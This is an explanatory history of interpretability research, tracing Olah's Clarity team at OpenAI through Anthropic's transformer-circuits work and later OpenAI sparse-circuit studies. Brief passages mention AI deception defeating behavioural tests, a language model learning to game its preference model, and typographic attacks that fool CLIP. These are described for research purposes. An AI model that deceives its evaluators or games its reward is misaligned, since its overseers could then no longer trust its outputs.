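# From OpenAI's Clarity team to Anthropic: the decision to reverse-engineer transformers

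## What is interpretability, and what changed in 2021?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Chris Olah led that work at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models, until December 2020. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project. The project became Anthropic, founded in early 2021. Olah was one of the co-founders, but judging by the author lists of later papers, most of his team did not go with him. By 2 June, the company had $124 million in funding (Tech Brew, *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*, 2021). On 22 December, it published its first paper on the inner workings of language models, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*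 (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which reverse-engineered a few very small models.

Olah's group at OpenAI had mostly studied networks that classify pictures. After he moved to Anthropic, his new group studied the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since. Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project on transformers. Distill, the online journal that had published the vision papers, was on hiatus, so the researchers set up their own site, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. On its front page, they say they are "going to try" to turn a transformer back into a computer program that people can understand.

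### Weights, neurons, activations and layers

A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list for the next layer. The unit that produces one entry of the list is a neuron, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. (Researchers also use "activations" for the whole list.) To get that number, the neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. In a common design it then replaces any negative total with zero:

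activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

A hypothetical neuron in a vision network receives two activations, one from a neuron that responds to wheels and one from a neuron that responds to car windows. Both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. If a picture contains both wheels and windows, and both incoming activations are 1, the total is 1 and the neuron fires. With wheels alone, the total is 0 and it doesn't fire. The two weights and the bias make the neuron compute "wheels AND windows". If the bias were 0, the neuron would fire on either.

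Training sets these numbers automatically. It starts with random weights, compares the network's output on an example with the desired output, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. After a very large number of such steps, the network performs well, but its developers never specified what any of the numbers are for. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, borrows Olah's phrase that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". An ordinary program is easier to explain because a person wrote each line for a reason.

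A vision network of the kind Olah's group studied takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a score for each category, such as a breed of dog. A language model takes text that software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. After "Barack", for instance, "Obama" should get a high probability. To write a paragraph, the program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model is trained to predict the next token in existing text, where the right answer is already known.

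Vision networks are easier to interpret than language models in some ways. The parts of a dog are close together in a picture, and a researcher can look at an image and see what a neuron responds to. In a text, the word that determines what comes next may be hundreds of tokens back. A language model therefore needs a mechanism for moving information between positions, and the vision networks have nothing closely comparable.

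A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream is a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the residual streams of earlier tokens to that of the current one. An MLP layer uses neurons to process each position separately. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the stream at each position into scores for the next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Because each layer only adds its result to the stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of the layers' outputs. Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

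### Features, circuits and the contrast with saliency maps

The two central terms come from the vision period. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning a single number that depends on the network's input. The paper claims that features correspond to directions. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron in a layer, and the weighted sum of their activations, say 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, measures how strongly the feature is present. The simplest direction uses only one neuron, which is why the early work could often refer to "the curve neuron" without mentioning directions. A feature counts as meaningful if it tracks a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

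A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The invented car neuron and its two inputs make a circuit of three features and two weights. Olah and colleagues examined circuits that often had fewer than a dozen features, and they presented the whole scheme as speculative. That caution was reasonable, because other researchers doubted that neurons that seem to detect objects really do, and suspected that they respond instead to texture or to patterns too faint for people to notice.

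Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the algorithms that its weights implement. People usually compare it to recovering a program's source code from the compiled, machine-readable version. In his 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared it to reading code whose definitions have been wiped out, with variables for "is it a line", "is it a wheel" and "is it a car", but only question marks after the equals signs. He signed the slides "OpenAI Clarity Team", the name of his group. His procedure, which he described as "not at all easy", is to understand the neurons first and then the weights between them. A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.7 between neuron 212 and neuron 40 without knowing what both neurons respond to. Only the first layer is exempt, because its weights connect directly to pixels and can be viewed as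 small images.

Olah also said that most interpretability research does not attempt this. Much of it identifies which parts of an input mattered. The best-known tool is the saliency map, which in its basic form shows, for every pixel, how much the network's score for "car" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large values appear bright. In a photograph of a car, the wheels and windows might be bright, and the viewer learns that the network was not relying on, for example, the road.

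This is useful to know, but it doesn't determine what the network computes, as the invented neuron shows. With a bias of −1, the neuron fires only if both wheels and windows are present, but with a bias of 0, either is enough. On a picture with both, a small increase in the wheel activation raises the output of both versions by the same amount, as does a small increase in the window activation. If the earlier layers are identical, the two saliency maps are therefore identical too. But on a picture of a bare wheel, only the version with a bias of 0 fires. Someone who had read the weights would have predicted this without the second picture.

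This kind of prediction is the main argument for the mechanistic approach. Olah and colleagues argue that researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights, and the result can prove them wrong. A heat map that merely looks plausible can't be disproved this way. Olah and colleagues concede that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the whole model. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit he and his collaborators had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters (weights and biases), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was optimistic about closing this gap and had several ideas for how to do it, though they were still unproven.

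### Training from human feedback

Anthropic's other early programme worked on the behaviour of language models rather than their internals. A model trained only to predict the next token just continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to turn such a model into an assistant that answers.

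First, the model produces two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one by a standard the developers have set, such as which is more helpful or less harmful. The developers collect many thousands of these choices.

Next they train a second network, the preference model, to predict the choices. It reads a request and a reply and returns a single score. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

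P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the preference model's weights to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model can then grade millions of replies that no person has seen, which would be slow and expensive for people to do.

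Finally, developers train the language model further. It writes replies, the preference model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers generally subtract a penalty from the score when the language model's probabilities drift far from where they started. Without this penalty, the language model tends to learn to produce odd texts that the preference model overrates.

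Nobody looks at how the language model produces a reply at any point. The preference model scores only the text, so two models that write the same replies receive the same scores, even if their internal computations differ. Suppose raters ask medical questions and reward correct answers. Training might strengthen a computation that retrieves the relevant facts. If the wording of the raters' questions mostly suggested the truth, training might also strengthen a computation that agrees with whatever the wording suggests. The difference would appear only later, when a user asked a question that contained a false assumption.

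Developers can test for that particular fault by asking such questions on purpose, and much safety work consists of tests like this. They find faults that someone has thought to look for. Amodei considers them least reliable when the suspected fault is deceit, because a deceptive system's answers can't be trusted. He compares it to finding out whether a man is a terrorist by asking him. Reading the model's computation directly would avoid this problem, but in 2021 nobody could do that for a model of useful size. The paper Anthropic published that December dealt with transformers of at most two layers, with the MLP layers removed.

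### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

The day of publication given for each paper from December 2021 onwards comes from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed.

- **2017:** Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert publish *Feature Visualization* in Distill.
- **2018:** Olah begins trying to explain neurons in vision models by their weights.
- **2019:** Carter and colleagues publish *Activation Atlas*.
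- **10 March 2020:** *Zoom In* appears, in Distill's series on circuits.
- **29 December 2020:** OpenAI announces the departure of Amodei and several colleagues.
- **Early 2021:** The departing group founds Anthropic.
- **April 2021:** The Distill series on circuits ends.
- **22 December 2021:** *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.
- **8 March 2022:** *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*.
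- **14 September 2022:** *Toy Models of Superposition*.
- **4 October 2023:** *Towards Monosemanticity*, on features in a one-layer transformer.
- **21 May 2024:** *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
- **27 March 2025:** *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.
- **24 July 2025:** *Automated Auditing*, on software agents that check models for faults.
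- **7 May 2026:** *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.
- **6 July 2026:** *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

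## What had the group learned from vision models?

By the end of 2020, Olah and his collaborators could explain small parts of one image classifier in detail. For some of its neurons, they knew what the neuron responded to, how earlier layers produced that response and which later neurons used it. The classifier was InceptionV1, a Google design also called GoogLeNet, trained to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. According to the project's overview in Distill, the network had about 10,000 neurons, few enough that a group could still hope to study them one by one.

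### From Google Brain to OpenAI

Some of the groundwork predates the Clarity team. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, before he joined OpenAI, and he told 80,000 Hours that several of his early approaches had failed. One described geometrically how networks bend their data, but it worked only for trivial systems. Another reduced the activations to fewer dimensions. He ended up with a procedure he called "almost stupidly simple", the neuron-by-neuron approach of his 2020 talk.

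His main tool was feature visualization, which creates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reviewed the ways of doing this, added new ones and published pictures for every channel of InceptionV1. Google's blog post announcing the article, also titled *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. In March 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan, both still at Google Brain, combined the technique with other methods in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and released Lucid, the software behind the pictures.

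A year later, researchers at OpenAI and Google worked together on activation atlases. An activation atlas is a large map of pictures, each showing a combination of neurons that fire together. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* names Olah and Schubert as OpenAI's authors and thanks three co-authors at Google: Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson. Carter (2019) announced the same research for Google in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*.

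By March 2020, all six people who wrote *Zoom In*, including Carter, listed OpenAI as their employer. The circuits series that the paper opened was therefore the OpenAI team's work, though it relied on tools from Google. Others on the team shared Olah's know-how. *Zoom In* credits Gabriel Goh with working out the mechanisms behind several neurons, Nick Cammarata with extending the method to much larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert with analysing a family of neurons that nobody had expected to find.

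### How feature visualization works

Training adjusts a network's weights. Feature visualization leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. It starts with an image of random noise, which the software runs through the network to get the chosen neuron's activation, *a*. For each pixel value *x*, the software then calculates how much *a* would rise if *x* rose slightly. (This is the derivative ∂a/∂x, the quantity that a basic saliency map displays.) It moves every value a little in the direction that increases the activation:

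new x = x + step size × ∂a/∂x

The software brightens each pixel if that would raise the activation and darkens it if brightening would lower the activation. Then it runs the new image through the network and repeats the calculation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a more elaborate version of this rule, with 2,560 steps for most of their images.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same weights at every position in the image. "The curve neuron" is a grid of identical units, called a channel, and the software usually raises the activation of the entire channel.

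Without further precautions, the image is unreadable because it fills with fine, high-contrast noise that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't occur in photographs. The researchers don't fully understand why, but they think part of the cause is layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which imprint a chequerboard pattern on the derivatives.

The remedy is regularization, which adds rules that keep the image closer to a natural one. One rule penalizes fine detail, for example by blurring the image slightly at every step, but this also removes real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step. A noise pattern that works only when its pixels line up exactly with the network's grid then no longer activates the neuron reliably, while a real curve still does after a small shift. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert moved the image by up to 16 pixels,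 turned it by up to 5 degrees and changed its size by up to 5 per cent. A third option, a separate model of what natural images look like, gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can no longer tell which details come from the network under study and which from the added model.

Collecting the photographs that activate a neuron most is a simpler way to study what it does, but it can mislead because a photograph contains many things at once. Many of the images that most activate one curve neuron in InceptionV1 are of clocks, and someone who saw only those might think it detects clocks. In an optimized image, the software adds only what increases the neuron's activation, so the image separates what causes the activation from what tends to appear with it.

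A single optimized image doesn't prove what a neuron does, because optimization usually finds one extreme example and the neuron may respond to other things as well. One neuron in *Feature Visualization* yields an image with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and optimized them to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. They concluded that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. For another neuron, the same procedure produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

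The image also shows little about a neuron's weaker responses. If a neuron fired strongly for curves and weakly for something unrelated, the optimized image would show only the curves. The later studies therefore always combined feature visualization with other tests.

### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues chose the comparison knowing this, because they thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might turn out false.

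The authors based the first claim, that features are meaningful and can be studied rigorously, on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons. The high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons that Schubert analysed, are their best answer to the suspicion that they saw only what they expected. These neurons fire when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. This contrast can help locate the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, but Olah said that he had never heard anyone predict that neurons would detect it. Schubert, Voss and colleagues found in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that the neurons also fire at changes of detail where no object ends, so they are not simply boundary detectors.

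The claim about circuits is that the weights between features are understandable too. One example in *Zoom In* is a circuit that spans four layers and recognizes dog heads. It has one pathway for heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right. At each stage, activity in either pathway suppresses the other. At the end, a neuron receives positive weights from both and fires for a head facing either way. The authors were surprised that training had found such an orderly solution, since a cruder network could have ignored direction and added up eyes, fur and snout wherever they occurred. They had read this mechanism off the weights but had not yet tested it by editing them, and *Zoom In* left that test to a future article.

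The third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The group called its evidence for this "anecdotal". It had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four well-known designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and a couple of low-level features in models trained on Places365, a dataset of buildings and scenes, instead of ImageNet. Other researchers had found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated. But neurons can correlate without computing the same thing, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would. A proper test would identify the same features over several layers of several models and then compare the weights connecting them.

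A year later, Olah made the claim more strongly, telling 80,000 Hours that the same features and circuits form again and again across models, with the same weights connecting the same neurons. He added that networks trained on buildings share early features with networks trained on ImageNet, but their late layers have neurons for the viewing angle of a building where the ImageNet models have neurons for dogs and cats. If the claim is true, researchers can catalogue features once and reuse the catalogue, but if it is mostly false, they have to start again with each new model or concentrate on a few important ones.

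### The curve detectors

The researchers studied one family of neurons far more closely than any other. It consists of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that these neurons really detect curves:

1. Feature visualization produces images of curves.
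2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flawed or slightly rotated ones.
3. Computer-drawn curves activate a neuron near its own orientation. Straight lines and sharp corners don't activate it strongly.
4. When the researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.
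5. The weights that lead into the neurons amount to a recognizable method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that draw on them respond to shapes with curves in them, such as circles and spirals.
7. When the researchers set the weights by hand according to that method, the new neurons behave much like the originals.

None of this is specific to curves, and the authors recommend the list as a general toolkit. It also guards against the weakness of feature visualization, since a neuron's second, unrelated function would probably show up in the photographs or the weights.

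Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) ran the most laborious of these tests in *Curve Detectors*, on 3b:379, the neuron with the clocks. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The groups were curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees from the orientation the neuron detects. The groups separated cleanly by activation, and the first group activated the neuron most strongly.

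Weak activations were less clearly tied to curves. The neuron fires in 11 per cent of cases, nearly always weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the images that produced these weak responses. He and his colleagues therefore weighted each activation by how often it occurs, to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's total output. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire.

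Such an explanation can become impossible to disprove if every unexplained response counts as a curve too faint to see. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages and could no longer be sure which faint ones were real. As a separate check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379, which shows what had pushed the neuron up or down, and turned the result into a picture. In many of the disputed images, this picture revealed a subtle curve. The check makes their reading plausible, but 55 per cent is a modest figure for one of the best-understood neurons in the network.

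Drawn curves gave a clearer result. The best ones activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. But barely visible changes to a curve sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues call the neurons "fragile".

The curve circuit builds these neurons mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position where the earlier neuron might fire. Between a simple curve detector and a full one with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, and the weights around it are near zero or slightly negative. The full detector therefore adds up small pieces of curve at the positions where they would form a larger one. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same positions, so a curve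 that bends the other way lowers the total. The pattern rotates with the orientation from one full detector to the next, so someone who understands one of the ten largely understands the others.

This account leaves out many smaller weights whose role the researchers don't know. Its 5 × 5 grids also merge two steps of the network and ignore an operation between them that sets negative values to zero. To find out whether these omissions matter, Cammarata and colleagues built an artificial network with handmade curve neurons, which they describe in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They showed the same drawn curves to this network and the original, and found that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah said that researchers could even splice such a hand-written piece into the original network in place of the part they had understood. The match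 between the two sets of neurons shows that the method the researchers read from the weights is enough to produce most of the behaviour. But the match is only approximate, and it can't rule out that the neglected weights matter for some unusual image.

### The car detector

A neuron about halfway through InceptionV1 detects cars. It works much like the invented wheels-and-windows neuron in the previous section, except that position also matters. Its weights are positive for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, as one would expect from the usual layout of a car.

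In the next layer, the network has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car signal over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers already knew of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it detects the whiskers and the shiny metal separately rather than some quality they share. The car circuit is evidence against the explanation that such neurons form because the network never learned to tell those things apart, since the network had a clean car detector and then mixed its signal with others.

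Olah and colleagues suggested that the network saves neurons this way, and they named the phenomenon superposition. In a made-up example, one neuron fires for poodles and cars, and another fires for beagles and cars. Either dog alone activates only one of these neurons, while a car activates both. A later neuron with a weight of 1 from each and a bias of −1 fires for the car but not for either dog alone, so the network can detect cars without having reserved an earlier neuron for them. A photograph of a poodle beside a beagle would also trigger the later neuron, so the saving is worthwhile only if such pictures are rare.

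The most troubling result of the period for the project was that some neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated features. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that researchers can't consider one at a time. "Zoom In" called polysemantic neurons "a major challenge for the circuits agenda". The group hoped either to convert them into pure features after training or to train networks that didn't mix features, but it had no working method for either.

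### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

The team's last large vision study examined OpenAI's CLIP, a newer kind of model that learns to match images with their captions instead of sorting them into fixed categories. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. The Spider-Man neuron fires for photographs and drawings of the character and for an image of his written name. Another fires for the colour yellow and for the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in people, the best known of which responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name.

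CLIP's early layers resembled those of other vision models, which Olah counted as further support for universality. About 5 per cent of the last layer had to do with geography, which Olah said he would never have guessed. The late layers also had neurons for almost every trait that American law protects against discrimination, including pregnancy, religion and disability. A developer worried about bias would probably have tested for gender and race, but Olah argued that looking inside the model had revealed risks nobody had thought to test for, such as discrimination against parents. A neuron for a trait doesn't show that the model treats people unfairly because of it, but developers who find one know to check.

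The study also led to a practical attack. CLIP has a neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes how the researchers used dollar signs to activate this neuron and make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* shows an apple that the model classifies as an iPod because of a handwritten note with that word on it. Chelsea Voss confirmed that these typographic attacks worked on two kinds of classifier built on CLIP, one trained on its activations and one that compares an image directly with written labels.

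The attacks came only partly from interpreting neurons. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks once it was clear that the model used text to classify images. The neurons helped explain why a particular string of characters would produce a particular mistake.

Researchers had already tested predictions from activation atlases and measured how often they succeeded. An atlas of how a network tells frying pans from woks suggested that it treated noodles as evidence for a wok. When the researchers pasted noodles into the corner of frying-pan pictures, the network mistook the pans for woks 45 per cent of the time. Other attacks that people designed using the atlases succeeded in up to 93 per cent of cases. Because these predictions could have failed, their success is evidence that the atlases identified features on which the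 network's decisions depend, though that is much less than a complete account of the computation.

### The limits of the work

Distill labelled the series "early stage exploratory research", and much of its evidence came from looking at pictures and judging whether they fitted the claims. Olah and colleagues accepted that other researchers might find this unscientific, but pointed out that the discovery of cells was also qualitative. The field had no agreed way to evaluate an explanation. Some researchers wanted a numerical benchmark and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users, while the Clarity team preferred small claims that an experiment could refute.

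Some of the judgements had no clear answer. One neuron in InceptionV1 seems at first to detect upward curves, but it also has confusing responses at two other angles. The photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Whether to call it a curve detector or a detector of tilted circles is partly a choice, and Cammarata and colleagues use it as an example of how subjective interpretability can be.

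The work was also slow. The team had expected to understand the curve family, ten of some 10,000 neurons, in a week, but spent months on it. They argued that this investigation was unusually deep, and that a feature visualization and a few photographs usually reveal a neuron's main function at a glance. That quick check is reasonable for cataloguing neurons, but the slow method is the relevant one for a safety claim, which also has to cover rare cases.

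The gap was even larger for language models, the largest of which had several million times as many parameters as the 50,000-parameter circuit Olah had cited. He suggested three ways to close it. First, recurring patterns, such as the rotated weights of the curve detectors, reduce the work. Second, if the stakes were high enough, society might pay for a great many people to inspect a network. Third, researchers might find larger structures, comparable to tissues in a body, that let them answer a safety question without explaining every neuron. Only the first suggestion had much support from the vision work.

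Gorton (2024) returned to the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, a tool the Clarity team didn't have. These are small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The ten curve neurons had left two large gaps in the range of orientations, which Cammarata and colleagues had partly explained by other neurons that respond to two orientations each. Gorton found curve detectors that were missing among the single neurons, and also found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent features a person can understand. These results support the claim that features are directions, but they also show that searching one neuron at a time had missed some features, even among the well-studied curve detectors.

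## Who moved to Anthropic, and what did OpenAI keep?

Seven people at OpenAI contributed to the circuits series: Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh, Chris Olah, Michael Petrov, Ludwig Schubert and Chelsea Voss. Only Olah also co-wrote Anthropic's first transformer paper, published in December 2021. Olah had led the team and took its research agenda to Anthropic. OpenAI kept most of the people who had worked on it, with at least four of the other six still there in March 2021.

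### The author lists

Distill's citation for the series also names Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim. Anyone could offer to contribute through a Slack channel, so being named in the citation doesn't show that someone worked at OpenAI. Individual papers list OpenAI as the employer of the other seven people named.

| | Employer in *Zoom In*, March 2020 | Employer in the CLIP study, March 2021 | Author or thanked in Anthropic's paper, December 2021 |
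|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | OpenAI | OpenAI | thanked |
| Carter | OpenAI | Observable | neither |
| Goh | OpenAI | OpenAI | thanked |
| Olah | OpenAI | none given | author |
| Petrov | OpenAI | OpenAI | neither |
| Schubert | OpenAI | none given | neither |
| Voss | not an author | OpenAI | thanked |

The employers for March 2021 come from the byline of the CLIP study by Goh and colleagues. Olah has no employer listed because he had left OpenAI three months earlier. Schubert has none listed either, which may mean that he had left too, but the byline doesn't show where he went. Carter had gone to Observable, which makes data visualization software.

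The study is weaker evidence of what the remaining members were working on by then. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he did his part while he was at OpenAI, so much of the research must predate the split. But Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021), published the same day as the study, still called Goh OpenAI's lead researcher on "CLARITY". The circuits series also continued for a few months, with three more articles after *Curve Circuits*. They covered ways of visualizing weights, how neurons form groups when a layer has several branches, and why the last layer of many vision models has weights in horizontal bands.

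The people who stayed could do this research without Olah. According to the CLIP study's contribution statement, Goh discovered the multimodal neurons, planned the project and built many of its tools. He and Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron. Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images and made the connection to neurons in the human brain, which became the article's theme. Olah helped with the framing, wrote the section on geographical neurons and mentored everyone else.

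Carter eventually joined Anthropic. Its *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) lists him as an author, and in April 2024 he and Olah were among the five people who signed a recruitment notice in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He probably joined between March 2021 and October 2023. That would mean two of the seven reached Anthropic, one of them by way of another company.

### The new group at Anthropic

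Anthropic's December 2021 paper has 25 authors, not all of whom were interpretability researchers. Earlier that year, Olah told 80,000 Hours that the whole company had 17 employees. According to the paper's contribution statement, its main ideas came from a year of conversations and experiments among Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda, Catherine Olsson and Olah.

The four say they can't fully separate their contributions, but they give examples. Elhage found evidence that some neurons clear old information from the residual stream, which encouraged the group to think of the stream as a communication channel. He also trained the paper's small models. Olsson examined dozens of neurons and attention heads in detail. Nanda improved the group's understanding of how attention heads use one another's outputs, and he and Olah analysed the small models. Olah developed the basic ideas, discovered induction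 heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it will come next), drafted the text and led the project.

Much of the remaining credit is for engineering. Elhage wrote Garcon with help from Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Olah. The library gives researchers access to the activations and weights of a model of any size. Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma managed the computing cluster. Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Ben Mann were also core contributors to the software for training large models, a project that involved most of Anthropic's technical staff. As Olah said in the interview, the usual research tools stop working for the largest language models, so a group that wants to study them has to build its own.

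The paper lists Anthropic as everyone's affiliation, so it doesn't show where the four core researchers had worked before. Some of the other authors had worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark. Askell and Clark had co-written the paper that introduced CLIP. None of these former OpenAI employees had contributed to the circuits series.

Olah therefore had to assemble a new group, and it was small for some time. By April 2024, Anthropic had 17 people working on interpretability, as many as the company had employed in 2021. The team had hired ten people in 2023, so if they all stayed, at most seven of the 17 had joined earlier. Anthropic estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide, which would put about a third of them on its own team.

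*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 authors. Only four of them were also listed on the December 2021 paper: Olah, Henighan, Andy Jones and Tom Conerly. Of the four researchers who developed the original framework, only Olah is on the 2025 list. He and Carter are the two authors from the Clarity team.

### Interpretability at OpenAI, 2023 and 2024

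At OpenAI, Goh and Cammarata also turned to language models. In May 2023 they and several colleagues published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which tried to automate the slowest part of the circuits work. GPT-4 was given pieces of text with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the explanation scored higher the closer those predictions were to the real activations. Most of the explanations for neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, scored poorly. One likely reason is that many of the neurons are polysemantic, and a short explanation can't cover everything such a neuron responds to.

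A year later OpenAI's researchers were using sparse autoencoders, the same tool as Anthropic. OpenAI announced that it had broken down GPT-4's internal representations into 16 million parts. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that this came only a few weeks after Anthropic had reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Goh wrote the accompanying paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and others.

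Sutskever and Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team but continued its interpretability research.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried the Clarity team's other idea, which was to train a network that doesn't mix meanings.

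All six authors worked at OpenAI, but none was among the seven people who worked on the circuits series. The senior author, Dan Mossing, led OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team, according to MIT Technology Review as quoted by the blog mishka_discord (2025). The paper thanks both Goh and Olah for discussions, so researchers at the two companies were still talking to each other. Jacob Coxon, another of the six, moved to Anthropic in 2026, though to work on training models, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

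In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, almost all the weights are nonzero, and each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that a network with many neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, should be less tangled. Such a network has little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

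To check whether this worked, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, depending on which mark opened it. For each task, they used an optimization procedure to search for the smallest set of components that kept the error below a fixed level when every other component was frozen at its average activation.

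The circuits the researchers found in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model could still do the task when they froze everything outside a circuit, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

A small circuit may still be impossible to understand, so Gao and colleagues also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in an early layer fires for both single and double quotation marks. Another neuron's activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the text. The sign of the copied activation determines which mark the model predicts.

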